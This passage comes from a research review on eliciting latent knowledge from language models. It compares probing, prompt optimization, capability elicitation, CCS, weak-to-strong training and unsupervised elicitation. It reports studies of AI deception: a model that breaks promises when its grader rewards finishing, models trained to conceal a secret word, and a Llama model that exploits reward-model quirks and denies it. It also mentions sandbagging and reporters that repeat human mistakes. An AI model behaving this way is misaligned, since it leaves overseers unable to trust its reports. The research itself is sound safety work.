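Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested which of the trained model's token choices matter. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually does,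 raised accuracy to 13.2 percent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent, although the trained model often writes that word before checking its work.

The table shows a larger run, with the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
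| Base model with some of the trained model's tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model catches up at 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But the combination solves more problems than the trained model, so the choices that make the model more accurate don't have to eliminate other solutions. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning, because 256 attempts don't cover everything a model might write.

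On the other side, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain a new ability just by getting better at steps it can already take. If a problem $q$ takes $M$ steps $s_1,\dots,s_M$ and they succeed independently, the chance of solving it is

$$P(q)\approx\prod_{j=1}^{M}P(s_j).$$

If a model has a 30 percent chance of getting each of five steps right, its chance of solving the whole problem is $0.3^5$, or 0.24 percent. At 70 percent per step, it is 16.8 percent. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its chance of success is below about 2.3 percent, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row. By that standard, the increase from 30 to 70 percent per step makes the model able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

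They trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, including one based on Rubik's Cube, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Yue and colleagues could accept all this and still say that the ability was there from the start. A model with a 0.24 percent chance per attempt has about a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. For short problems, then, the disagreement is largely about how many attempts to allow. It has practical consequences when problems are long, because the base model's successes become too rare to find by sampling. With 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 30 to 90 percent raises the chance of a full solution from about one in 29 billion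 to 12 percent.

It is harder to tell whether training also produces new strategies. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and write expressions with structures they hadn't seen. *OMEGA* (2025) reports less success in math. Training improved individual skills but often didn't help with problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

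*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a reason. Its experiments began with models fine-tuned to reason forward from the start of a problem, backward from the end, or in either direction at random. Reinforcement learning then taught the models with both strategies to choose the better one for each problem. Models with only one strategy got stuck at about 50 to 60 percent on harder problems because they had no better strategy to choose.

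The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes existing steps more reliable and combines them, sometimes solving problems that the model could not solve in practice before. There is much less evidence that it invents strategies. Most of these experiments used small models, though, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that longer training can add more.

### Someone has to check the answers

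All these kinds of elicitation require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Factual-recall probing gets its answers from databases, AutoPrompt uses training examples with known answers, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi look up the identifiers in a catalog. Reinforcement learning can do without worked solutions, but it still needs a program to check whether results are correct.

Because Greenblatt and colleagues know the password, they can also measure how well the model performs when nothing is hidden and how far a method falls short of that. An evaluator testing an ordinary model doesn't know that upper limit, but can still check whether the model's code passes its tests or whether the model got into the network.

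## What success in one sense shows about another

ELK differs from factual-recall probing, prompt optimization and capability elicitation mainly in who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

| | Factual-recall probing | Prompt optimization | Capability elicitation | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers want | Facts the model has stored | The wording with the best score | The best performance the model can reach | Honest answers about what the model knows |
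| Who already knows the answer | The researcher, from a database | The researcher, for the training examples | A person or program that can check results | Possibly nobody except the model |
| Access to the model | Inputs and outputs; activations for probes | Inputs and outputs; gradients for methods like AutoPrompt | Prompts and tools, often fine-tuning | Its internals, and the ability to train it |
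| Success | Right answers to questions with known answers | A higher score on new examples | Performance close to the model's real limit | Honest answers even where nobody can check |
| Typical failure | Missing a stored fact, or crediting a lucky guess | A prompt that fits the test's most common answers | Missing an ability, or teaching a new one | A reporter that says what a person would say |

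The method alone doesn't show which problem a researcher is working on. A probe can measure stored facts or act as a reporter, and fine-tuning can draw out an ability or train a reporter. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for telling whether fine-tuning has drawn out an existing ability or taught a new one.

### A thousand questions

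Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the SmartVault and gets 100 of them wrong because the camera footage is misleading in a way the evaluator can't detect. A direct translator attached to a model that knows every answer gets all 1,000 right, so it agrees with 900 of the labels. A human simulator predicts what the evaluator would say, including the mistakes, so it agrees with all 1,000 labels.

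Anyone who chooses between two prompts or two fine-tuned models by their agreement with these labels will choose the human simulator, which agrees with 100 percent of them, over the direct translator, which agrees with 90 percent. AutoPrompt's search would also select the human simulator, because it favors prompts that make the labels more probable. The table shows how many answers count as correct under this and other scoring methods.

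| Scored on | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 labels | 900 | 1,000 |
| Only the 900 right labels | 900 | 900 |
| The 900 right labels and 10 corrected ones | 910 | 900 |
| All 1,000 labels, after correcting 10 of the wrong ones | 910 | 990 |
| The true answers to all 1,000 questions | 1,000 | 900 |

Real models fall somewhere between the two reporters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker models, which stood in for the fallible evaluator. In many cases, the strong models agreed with the labels more often than the labels were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, if 900 of 1,000 labels are right and a model agrees with 940, at least 40 of its answers repeat a wrong label.

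Burns and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by using such labels to select a model. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the accuracy gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on true answers. On language tasks, choosing when to stop training by the true answers recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than choosing by the weak labels.

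But the strong models did more than imitate their weak supervisors. With labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two, and larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic, because their models had little practice at predicting what a weak model would say. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say.

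### Leaving out the hard cases

If the evaluator could remove exactly the 100 wrong labels, the two reporters would tie at 900. A tie is better than a score that favors the human simulator, but it gives no reason to prefer the direct translator.

Removing exactly those 100 is also difficult, because the evaluator doesn't know which ones they are. Suppose the evaluator drops the 300 questions that seem hardest, and this removes 95 of the 100 mistakes. Of the remaining 700 labels, 5 are wrong. The direct translator matches 695 of them and the human simulator matches all 700, so the human simulator still fits the labels better.

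Dropping hard cases can still help if something else favors the direct translator. Say that a penalty on the reporter's inner workings is worth $b$ labels in the direct translator's favor, and that $n$ right labels and $m$ wrong ones remain. The direct translator wins if

$$n+b>n+m,\quad\text{or simply}\quad b>m.$$

With all the labels, the penalty has to be worth more than 100 of them, but after the evaluator drops the hard cases, it only has to be worth more than 5. Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument in an appendix on data errors. If training favored the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would still do so despite some small number of mistakes. They suggest several ways to reduce these mistakes, such as penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training another AI to point out how the person might be mistaken. They are more worried about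 the tie, since they see many promising ways to reduce errors but no clear way to make training favor honesty.

Current models can score equally well on the labels and still differ. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models do what their developers want or what the grader, the program that scores them in training, will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

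To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. They gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. This test doesn't require better labels, but it measures only whose preferences a model follows, so it can't be used to find out whether the diamond is still there.

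### Trusted answers for a few

Suppose someone opens the vault and finds the true answers to 10 of the 100 questions that the evaluator got wrong. Scored on only these 10 answers and the 900 right labels, the direct translator wins by 910 to 900. But if the other 90 wrong labels stay in, the human simulator wins by 990 to 910. With $c$ labels corrected, the direct translator scores $900+c$ and the human simulator scores $1{,}000-c$, so the evaluator would have to correct more than 50 of the 100 to put the direct translator ahead. Alternatively, counting each of the 10 trusted answers as ten ordinary labels would give the direct translator 1,000 points and the human simulator 990.

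The trusted answers rule out a simulator of this evaluator, but not a simulator of a better-informed person who would get those 10 right and the other 90 wrong. Both that second simulator and the direct translator score 910 on the 900 right labels and the 10 trusted answers.

Random checks would make this less likely. If the better-informed person gets 20 of the 100 questions wrong, 10 questions drawn at random have only about a 10 percent chance of including none of those 20. But trusted answers exist only for the questions that somebody found a way to check, and those are the ones a better-informed person is most likely to get right.

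Correcting labels can still be worthwhile in practice. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on unreliable examples learn to imitate the errors, and that using people's feedback to fix the examples works better than using it to train the model further.

### The case for treating them as one problem

A model can store one thing and output another, as BERT does when it answers "Intel" to the question about DirectX, as a password-locked model does without its password, and as the SmartVault's predictor does. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-expression" for a model's ability to express its knowledge faithfully. Failures include not stating facts the model has stored, doing much worse after a small change to the prompt, and giving biased answers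 to suit the user's views. Someone who accepts this grouping has little reason to separate ELK from research on recall and prompting.

ELK also depends on models storing some knowledge they don't state, which recall research can test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* argues that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It cites findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are right and that probes can find information about truth without labels.

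The methods may carry over too, including probes like the one Gekhman and colleagues used in *Inside-Out*. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a setup closer to the SmartVault in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for instance, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

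Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They scored the probes by how often they ranked a true statement above a false one. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on true answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best of the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions closed 75 percent of that gap. So these models still contained the right answers when they gave wrong ones, and a probe trained without any examples from Bob could find many of those right answers.

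A method like this can be useful without being very accurate, as long as its mistakes differ from the evaluator's. Suppose a probe gets 80 percent of the 1,000 questions right, and its mistakes are independent of the evaluator's. It will disagree with about 80 of the 100 wrong labels and about 180 of the 900 right ones. Someone who rechecks those 260 labels will find that about 31 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent of labels picked at random. Better recall methods could therefore supply some of the many reporters that the 2021 report recommends training.

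### The case for keeping them apart

A human simulator would do very well on LAMA, because a simulated person with an encyclopedia would say that Einstein was born in 1879. Even a perfect score therefore can't show whether a model reports what it knows or what people believe. And a perfectly honest reporter attached to a model that has learned few facts would get a low score. LAMA's answers are known, so it doesn't test the difficulty that the 2021 report is about, that the people supplying the labels may be wrong and have no way to find out.

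Methods may do well on questions with known answers for reasons that don't apply to other questions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train on easy questions or use no labels. In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

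In these experiments, the methods found whatever feature was most prominent in the model, which was not always truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one task where people scored 60 percent, its method reached 80 percent without any labels, as did training on the true answers. But the method failed when the "better" poems were the ones that mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no information about. If what people believe is more prominent in a model than what is true, a method of this kind could produce a human simulator.

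Canavan and colleagues warn that on questions nobody can check, such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious harm. They could detect the failures in their own experiments only because they knew the correct answers.

Mallen and colleagues note that experiments on questions human experts can't answer would have no true answers to measure progress against. Any experiment on ELK therefore needs an answer key, and having one doesn't make the experiment irrelevant. Its relevance depends on whether the method itself uses the answers to the hard questions. AutoPrompt searches for a prompt using right answers to the same kind of question it will be tested on, whereas the probes in the Alice and Bob experiment get no answers from Bob's prompts. The fact that the answers are known is therefore a good reason not to read LAMA or AutoPrompt scores as progress on ELK, but a much weaker reason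 to discount experiments that withhold the answers until the end.

### Which inferences hold

If a model correctly answers a question that is hard to guess, it has stored the answer, so there is something for an ELK method to find. But the model might not give the same answer to an evaluator who believed otherwise. A wrong answer shows even less, because a model that has stored the fact may be imitating someone who is mistaken.

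A prompt that scores better on new questions with reliable answers is a better prompt for questions of that kind. When a fallible evaluator does the scoring, a higher score indicates a better prompt only up to a point. If the model agrees with the evaluator more often than the evaluator is right, it must be repeating some of the evaluator's mistakes, and it may be repeating some at much lower levels of agreement.

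Successful capability elicitation shows that a model can do a task. A model that learns through fine-tuning to detect tampering that people have staged might still fail to report tampering that would fool everyone. If extensive fine-tuning on reliable labels never gets a model above chance, that is some evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

In the other direction, a solution to ELK would help with factual recall. Researchers could ask a model for a birth year and know that the answer was its best guess. But this might not recover every stored fact, because the reporter in the 2021 report extracts what the predictor has inferred about its current situation, which may not include facts unrelated to the input. An honest reporter also would not find the best prompt for a task or write better code. It could help reveal sandbagging if the model knows that it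 is underperforming and someone asks.

Failures carry over more reliably than successes. If a method can't find the truth when researchers have the answers, there is no reason to trust it when they don't. Canavan and colleagues trained several methods on sets of computer commands in which 99 or 100 percent were safe, much as most footage from a vault would show no tampering. They then tested whether the methods ranked safe commands above malicious ones, where random ranking would score 0.5. None of the methods that learned from these commands scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

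## The papers that joined the two vocabularies

The words "latent knowledge" from the 2021 report's title appeared again a year later in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to answer yes-or-no questions like "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" from a model's activations, without using labels or relying on the model's outputs. They worried that a model trained to imitate people will copy their mistakes, and that a model trained to get high ratings may make mistakes the raters can't detect.

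They cite the 2021 report in a discussion of truthful models. They write that ELK, like their own problem, is about getting models to reveal what they know "even in cases where humans cannot evaluate that knowledge", but they describe ELK as a "worst-case theoretical problem" and their own as "an empirical problem that we can make progress on using current models".

Earlier in the same discussion, they use "elicit" as prompting researchers did. They describe zero-shot prompting (asking a model a question without giving it any examples) as one of the main ways of "eliciting what models know". Their citations for this include a tutorial by Robert Logan, Sameer Singh and others. Logan and Singh had both worked on AutoPrompt, but they cite neither AutoPrompt nor LAMA.

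### Truth as consistency

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and outputs the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that they are true. Exactly one of them should be true, so training adjusts the probe to minimize the average, over all the questions, of

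$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, but then the second term would be 0.25. To stop the probe from detecting the words "Yes" and "No", the researchers first subtract the average activation for each of the two kinds of statement.

The paper tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for zero-shot prompting and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on the right answers. These averages leave out T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. With T0 included, CCS's advantage over prompting would be only 1.2 points. All six models are now very old, and the paper matters more for the research it started than for these scores.

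"Without supervision" also has a small exception, because CCS sorts the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both possible labelings and kept the higher score, though they describe how a researcher could in principle avoid this.

Few of the ten datasets have much to do with stored facts. Two are for judging whether a review is positive, two for identifying a text's topic, two for natural language inference, and one for answering questions about a supplied passage. The other three are for testing common sense or predicting how a story continues. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, contrasting work on factuality with their own broader interest in truthfulness, which "also includes procedural knowledge" such as reasoning.

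One experiment comes closer to ELK. The researchers put nonsense at the start of the prompt, such as the question "What is the square root of banana?" with the answer "42". This lowered the zero-shot accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. So the activations still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving. Whether the model was imitating falsehoods is less clear. Most of the other models performed well despite the nonsense, and correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may just have disrupted UnifiedQA's performance.

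### Banana, Shed and Alice

The argument for CCS is that few features of a model other than truth are likely to be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent. For example, suppose a probe gives $p^+=1$ and $p^-=0$ when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The paper also proves, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any other such property, there is a second probe that has exactly the same loss and follows that property.

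One such property is whether people would answer "yes". The loss therefore can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, just as ordinary training on labels couldn't in the 2021 report. The theorems don't show that training will find a bad probe, or even that a simple probe could represent one. For instance, a probe that only takes a weighted sum of activations might not be able to count words.

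Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each movie-review prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the last word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 percent accuracy, though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

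A more realistic version added the opinion of a character, Alice, on each review. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which probably made her opinion more prominent. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alice had to be even more emphatic for the effect to be as clear. In a third version, the prompt described only Alice's general outlook. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes still answered as Alice would.

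The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews. When the researchers plotted the activations, the reviews separated most clearly by Alice's opinion, and within each of those groups by sentiment. But the method had no criterion for choosing which of the two to report. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

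Their paper also joins the two vocabularies. They use "knowledge" as shorthand for "real-world information encoded in the weights", which would suit LAMA. In the next paragraph they cite the 2021 report for the idea of eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which they want to do to detect dishonesty. But most of the knowledge in these experiments is whether a review is positive, which a model gets from reading the review, not from its weights.

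### From knowledge to capabilities

Collin Burns, by then at OpenAI, also led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the 2023 study in which strong models learned from the labels of weak ones. Its subtitle is "Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision". In the text, the researchers also want to elicit "what the strong model already knows", and they treat this as the same thing. They fine-tune a strong model on the right answers and use its score as a ceiling, which they say should correspond to "everything the strong model knows". Their main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

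$$\text{PGR}=\frac{a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}}-a_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $a$ is accuracy and the student is the strong model trained on weak labels. If the weak model scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The researchers describe ELK as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge from a superhuman model "even under worst case assumptions". They write that their own setup can serve as "a general methodology for empirically studying problems like ELK and honesty", and they list CCS under "recent empirical work on ELK". A year earlier, Burns and colleagues had described ELK only as a similar problem with a different framing.

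How well the setup fits ELK depends on the task. The language tasks fit well, because the strong model could either copy the mistakes in the weak labels or correct them. The chess puzzles fit less well, because finding the best move is an ability, not a report about something. In the third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, people's judgments are the right answers, so a perfect human simulator would get a perfect score. The strong models also did worst on this task, usually recovering only about 10 percent of the gap.

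One of the methods is a penalty of the general kind that the 2021 report considers. It adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they conflict with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. In a handful of cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. These results are encouraging, but the method depends on the student's confident predictions being about the truth. A model that was very confident about what people would say might instead become a better human simulator.

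The researchers looked at the true answers many times while developing their methods, which could have inflated the results. To limit this, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### Elicitation without labels

Burns and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the OpenAI study, also co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* in 2025, this time at Anthropic. They wanted to elicit "specific concepts or skills" without even the weak labels. They start from much the same difficulty as ELK, that for superhuman models it is "difficult or impossible to get high-quality human supervision". But they don't mention ELK or cite the 2021 report, which Burns had cited in both earlier papers.

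They do cite CCS, as one of the most representative works on unsupervised elicitation and as a way to "find latent knowledge". In a separate paragraph on "latent capabilities", they cite Yue and colleagues' finding that base models catch up with trained ones when given enough attempts. They thus use work on both knowledge and capabilities as evidence that the model already has most of what it needs.

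The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has the model label a set of examples itself. A program starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time, looking for a set $D$ with a high value of

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ from the example $x_i$ and all the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For example, the dataset might contain the statements "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with their reversals. Labeling both statements true and both reversals false creates no contradictions, and neither does the opposite labeling. The model's own concept of harmlessness makes the first labeling more predictable,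 so ICM scores it higher.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama models on these labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of these models, CCS, and models fine-tuned on external labels.

| Test | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (right answers) |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (right answers) |
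| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's choices) |

TruthfulQA is the most interesting of these for ELK because many people get its questions wrong. A reporter that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on it, so ICM evidently found something better than popular belief. It may still have found what well-informed people believe, since the misconceptions are so common that others have probably corrected them in writing. The third test can't separate truth from human opinion at all, because its right answers are the majority choices of four people.

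The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on ICM's labels. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code.

They say that predicting labels from one another answers the objection of Farquhar and colleagues, since logical consistency alone allows too many features. This method clearly works much better than CCS on these tests. But the sum in $U$ rewards any concept that the model can apply confidently, including Alice's opinion if every prompt stated it.

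Canavan and colleagues tested something close to this in 2026. They reserve "unsupervised elicitation" for methods that use no labels and describe the goal as "truthful outputs on tasks which are beyond human capability". That is nearly the goal of ELK, but they don't cite the 2021 report either. In a diagram of features that a model may represent more prominently than truth, they list "human beliefs" first. This amounts to ELK's human simulator, though they don't use that term.

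They used a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. It repeatedly relabels the examples using its own earlier labels, and it had produced labels of similar accuracy in other work. It succeeded where the other methods failed on one task, recognizing sexually explicit comments. Its labels followed the question in the prompt, while the other methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

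Canavan and colleagues also combined solutions to math problems with political value judgments typical of liberals or conservatives. A good method should be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. Some methods were quite good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, but all of them were nearly as confident about the political claims as about the math. This is a problem for anyone who takes a method's confidence as a sign that the model knows something.

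One remedy from Canavan and colleagues resembles the 2021 report's advice to train many reporters. They combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least one tracked the truth. Some of these combinations were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than political leaning when judging politicians' statements, but none was reliable across all the tests. But they took a weighted sum of the probes' scores, in which many other probes can easily outweigh an accurate one, while the 2021 report advises distrusting a plan if even one reporter flags a problem.

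*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes ICM as one of several ways for language models to improve their accuracy without external supervision, along with debate between models. Saying that ICM improves a model is a different claim from saying that it brings out what the model already knew.

### How research on stored facts cites the 2022 paper

Researchers who study stored facts also read the 2022 paper, and three later papers show what they used it for. None of the three papers cites the 2021 report.

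Wu and colleagues, who measured what models know with lists of names and dates, divide earlier methods into those that use a model's responses and those that use its internals. They cite the 2022 paper as an example of the second kind, describing a method that uses "activation functions" to determine "whether factual information can be extracted from the model". The term is incorrect, because CCS uses activations, while an activation function is a fixed formula inside the network. The description is also narrower than the original. CCS could in principle judge whether Einstein was born in 1879, but someone would have to propose the year first, and none of the ten datasets tests facts of this kind. The citation also leaves out the possibility that a model might report what people believe instead of what it knows.

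Ghosal and colleagues, who studied why fine-tuning on obscure facts makes models worse at recalling others, cite the 2022 paper twice. In their introduction, they cite it as one of three works showing that models "answer questions incorrectly even when they know the right answer", and they conclude that current fine-tuning may be falling short. The paper's experiment with UnifiedQA supports this reasonably well. Later they write that unsupervised probes "can reveal factual associations in language models", even when the output is wrong. In their own work, a factual association is a link between a subject and an answer, such as Chrysler and the USA. The 2022 paper gives little evidence about such links, because it mostly tested its probes on reviews, topics and inferences.

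These citations aren't unreasonable, because CCS shows that activations can contain answers that a model doesn't output, and Ghosal and colleagues have a theory of how that can happen with facts. In their theory, though, the cause is too little attention to the name in the question. Answering as a mistaken person would is a different problem, which more attention to the name wouldn't fix.

The third paper is further from both subjects. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's activations reveal the field a question belongs to (math, biomedicine, law or the humanities). They measured how the activations vary from layer to layer while the model reads the question, and called the patterns "latent domain-related trajectories". A classifier that used the activations to choose a model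 to answer each question improved accuracy by 12.3 percent over models fine-tuned for each field.

Hipolito Garcia and colleagues list the 2022 paper twice in their references, dated 2023 and 2024. They cite one entry for research on "factual knowledge" in hidden states and the other for probing on "closed-ended tasks", which have a fixed set of answers. The second description is accurate, since CCS always compares two given answers. They also cite Mallen and colleagues' paper on Alice and Bob, which has the full phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" in its title. In Hipolito Garcia and colleagues' own experiments, "latent" describes a pattern in the activations that reveals whether a question is about law or medicine, which is usually obvious to anyone who reads the question.

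## What papers cite the 2021 report for

Shin and colleagues claimed in 2020 that a good prompt can elicit knowledge from a language model. The 2021 report would be the wrong source for that claim because it is about honest answers, although its title uses similar words.

Searches combining the report's title and authors with terms from prompting and fine-tuning found no papers that make this mistake. They did find papers that discuss ELK itself and credit it to someone else.

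### Eight papers

These searches, and leads from other work on ELK, turned up eight papers that cite the report. Four date from 2022 and 2023: Burns and colleagues' paper on CCS, the critique of it by Farquhar and colleagues, OpenAI's weak-to-strong study, and Mallen and colleagues' paper on models that give wrong answers when the prompt mentions Bob. Two papers from 2026, one by Friedl and colleagues and one on *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, explain the ELK problem before building on it. The other two are about models that hide something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) try to get a secret word out of a model. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) get a model to admit to misbehavior it has learned to deny.

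The table sorts the papers by the sentence that cites the report or, for Mallen and colleagues, by the definition of ELK in their abstract.

| Paper | What the report is there for | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|
| Friedl and colleagues | The definition of ELK, and how a harmless AI could still be dishonest | The report's own problem |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | The definition of ELK and the two reporters | The report's own problem |
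| Weak-to-strong study | A worst-case problem that its experiments could help with | The report's own problem |
| Burns and colleagues | A problem similar to theirs | Truth read from activations |
| Farquhar and colleagues | The idea of eliciting latent knowledge, as a way to detect dishonesty | Truth read from activations |
| Mallen and colleagues | ELK, as a search for patterns in activations | Truth read from activations |
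| Cywiński and colleagues | Untested ideas for eliciting hidden knowledge | Concealed information |
| Dietz and colleagues | Methods for eliciting truths that outputs don't reflect | Concealed information |

None of the eight papers cites the report for stored facts, prompting or drawing out capabilities. The weak-to-strong study and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* both rely on fine-tuning, but they cite the report for ELK.

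These eight papers don't show how common each use is. Most are about AI safety, and researchers in that field are the least likely to misunderstand the report. A stray citation in a paper on, say, prompts for doctors would be hard to find by the same method. Even a random sample of eight would be too small. If one in ten citing papers used the report for an older idea, such a sample would have a 43 percent chance of including none of them.

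### Knowledge that a model hides

In the 2021 report, an AI can give false answers without any motive to deceive, as the human simulator does. Friedl and colleagues cite the report for this kind of failure, saying that even an "otherwise benign" system may fail to generalize honestly. They cite other work for the danger that an AI might deceive people in pursuit of its own goals.

Cywiński and colleagues cite the report less carefully. After discussing models that lie to their operators and pursue hidden goals, they cite it for the claim that researchers have hypothesized various ways of eliciting "such hidden knowledge". The report does contain many untested ideas, but they are for a model whose operators can't check its answers, whether or not it is hiding knowledge.

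Their experiment is based on the board game Taboo. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a different secret word, such as "smile", without ever saying it. A copy won't confirm its word if the player guesses it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

Asking for the word directly never worked. Cywiński and colleagues then tried the logit lens, which converts the activations in a middle layer into predictions of the next token. With ten attempts per model and five guesses per attempt, this found the word at least once for 75 percent of the models. The best method was to have another language model read the hints and guess the word, which required no access to activations. With one guess per attempt, it was right at least once for 95 percent of the models.

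An outsider can usually work out the model's secret from what it says, but couldn't discover undetectable tampering that way. Cywiński and colleagues don't expect guessing from hints to work in harder cases, and treat its success mainly as evidence that the hints are good.

Dietz and colleagues' experiment is closer to the report than their citation suggests. They started with a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, even when they are irrelevant. Dietz and colleagues added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The model answers with the adapter off, then reviews its answer with the adapter on, as an "honest persona".

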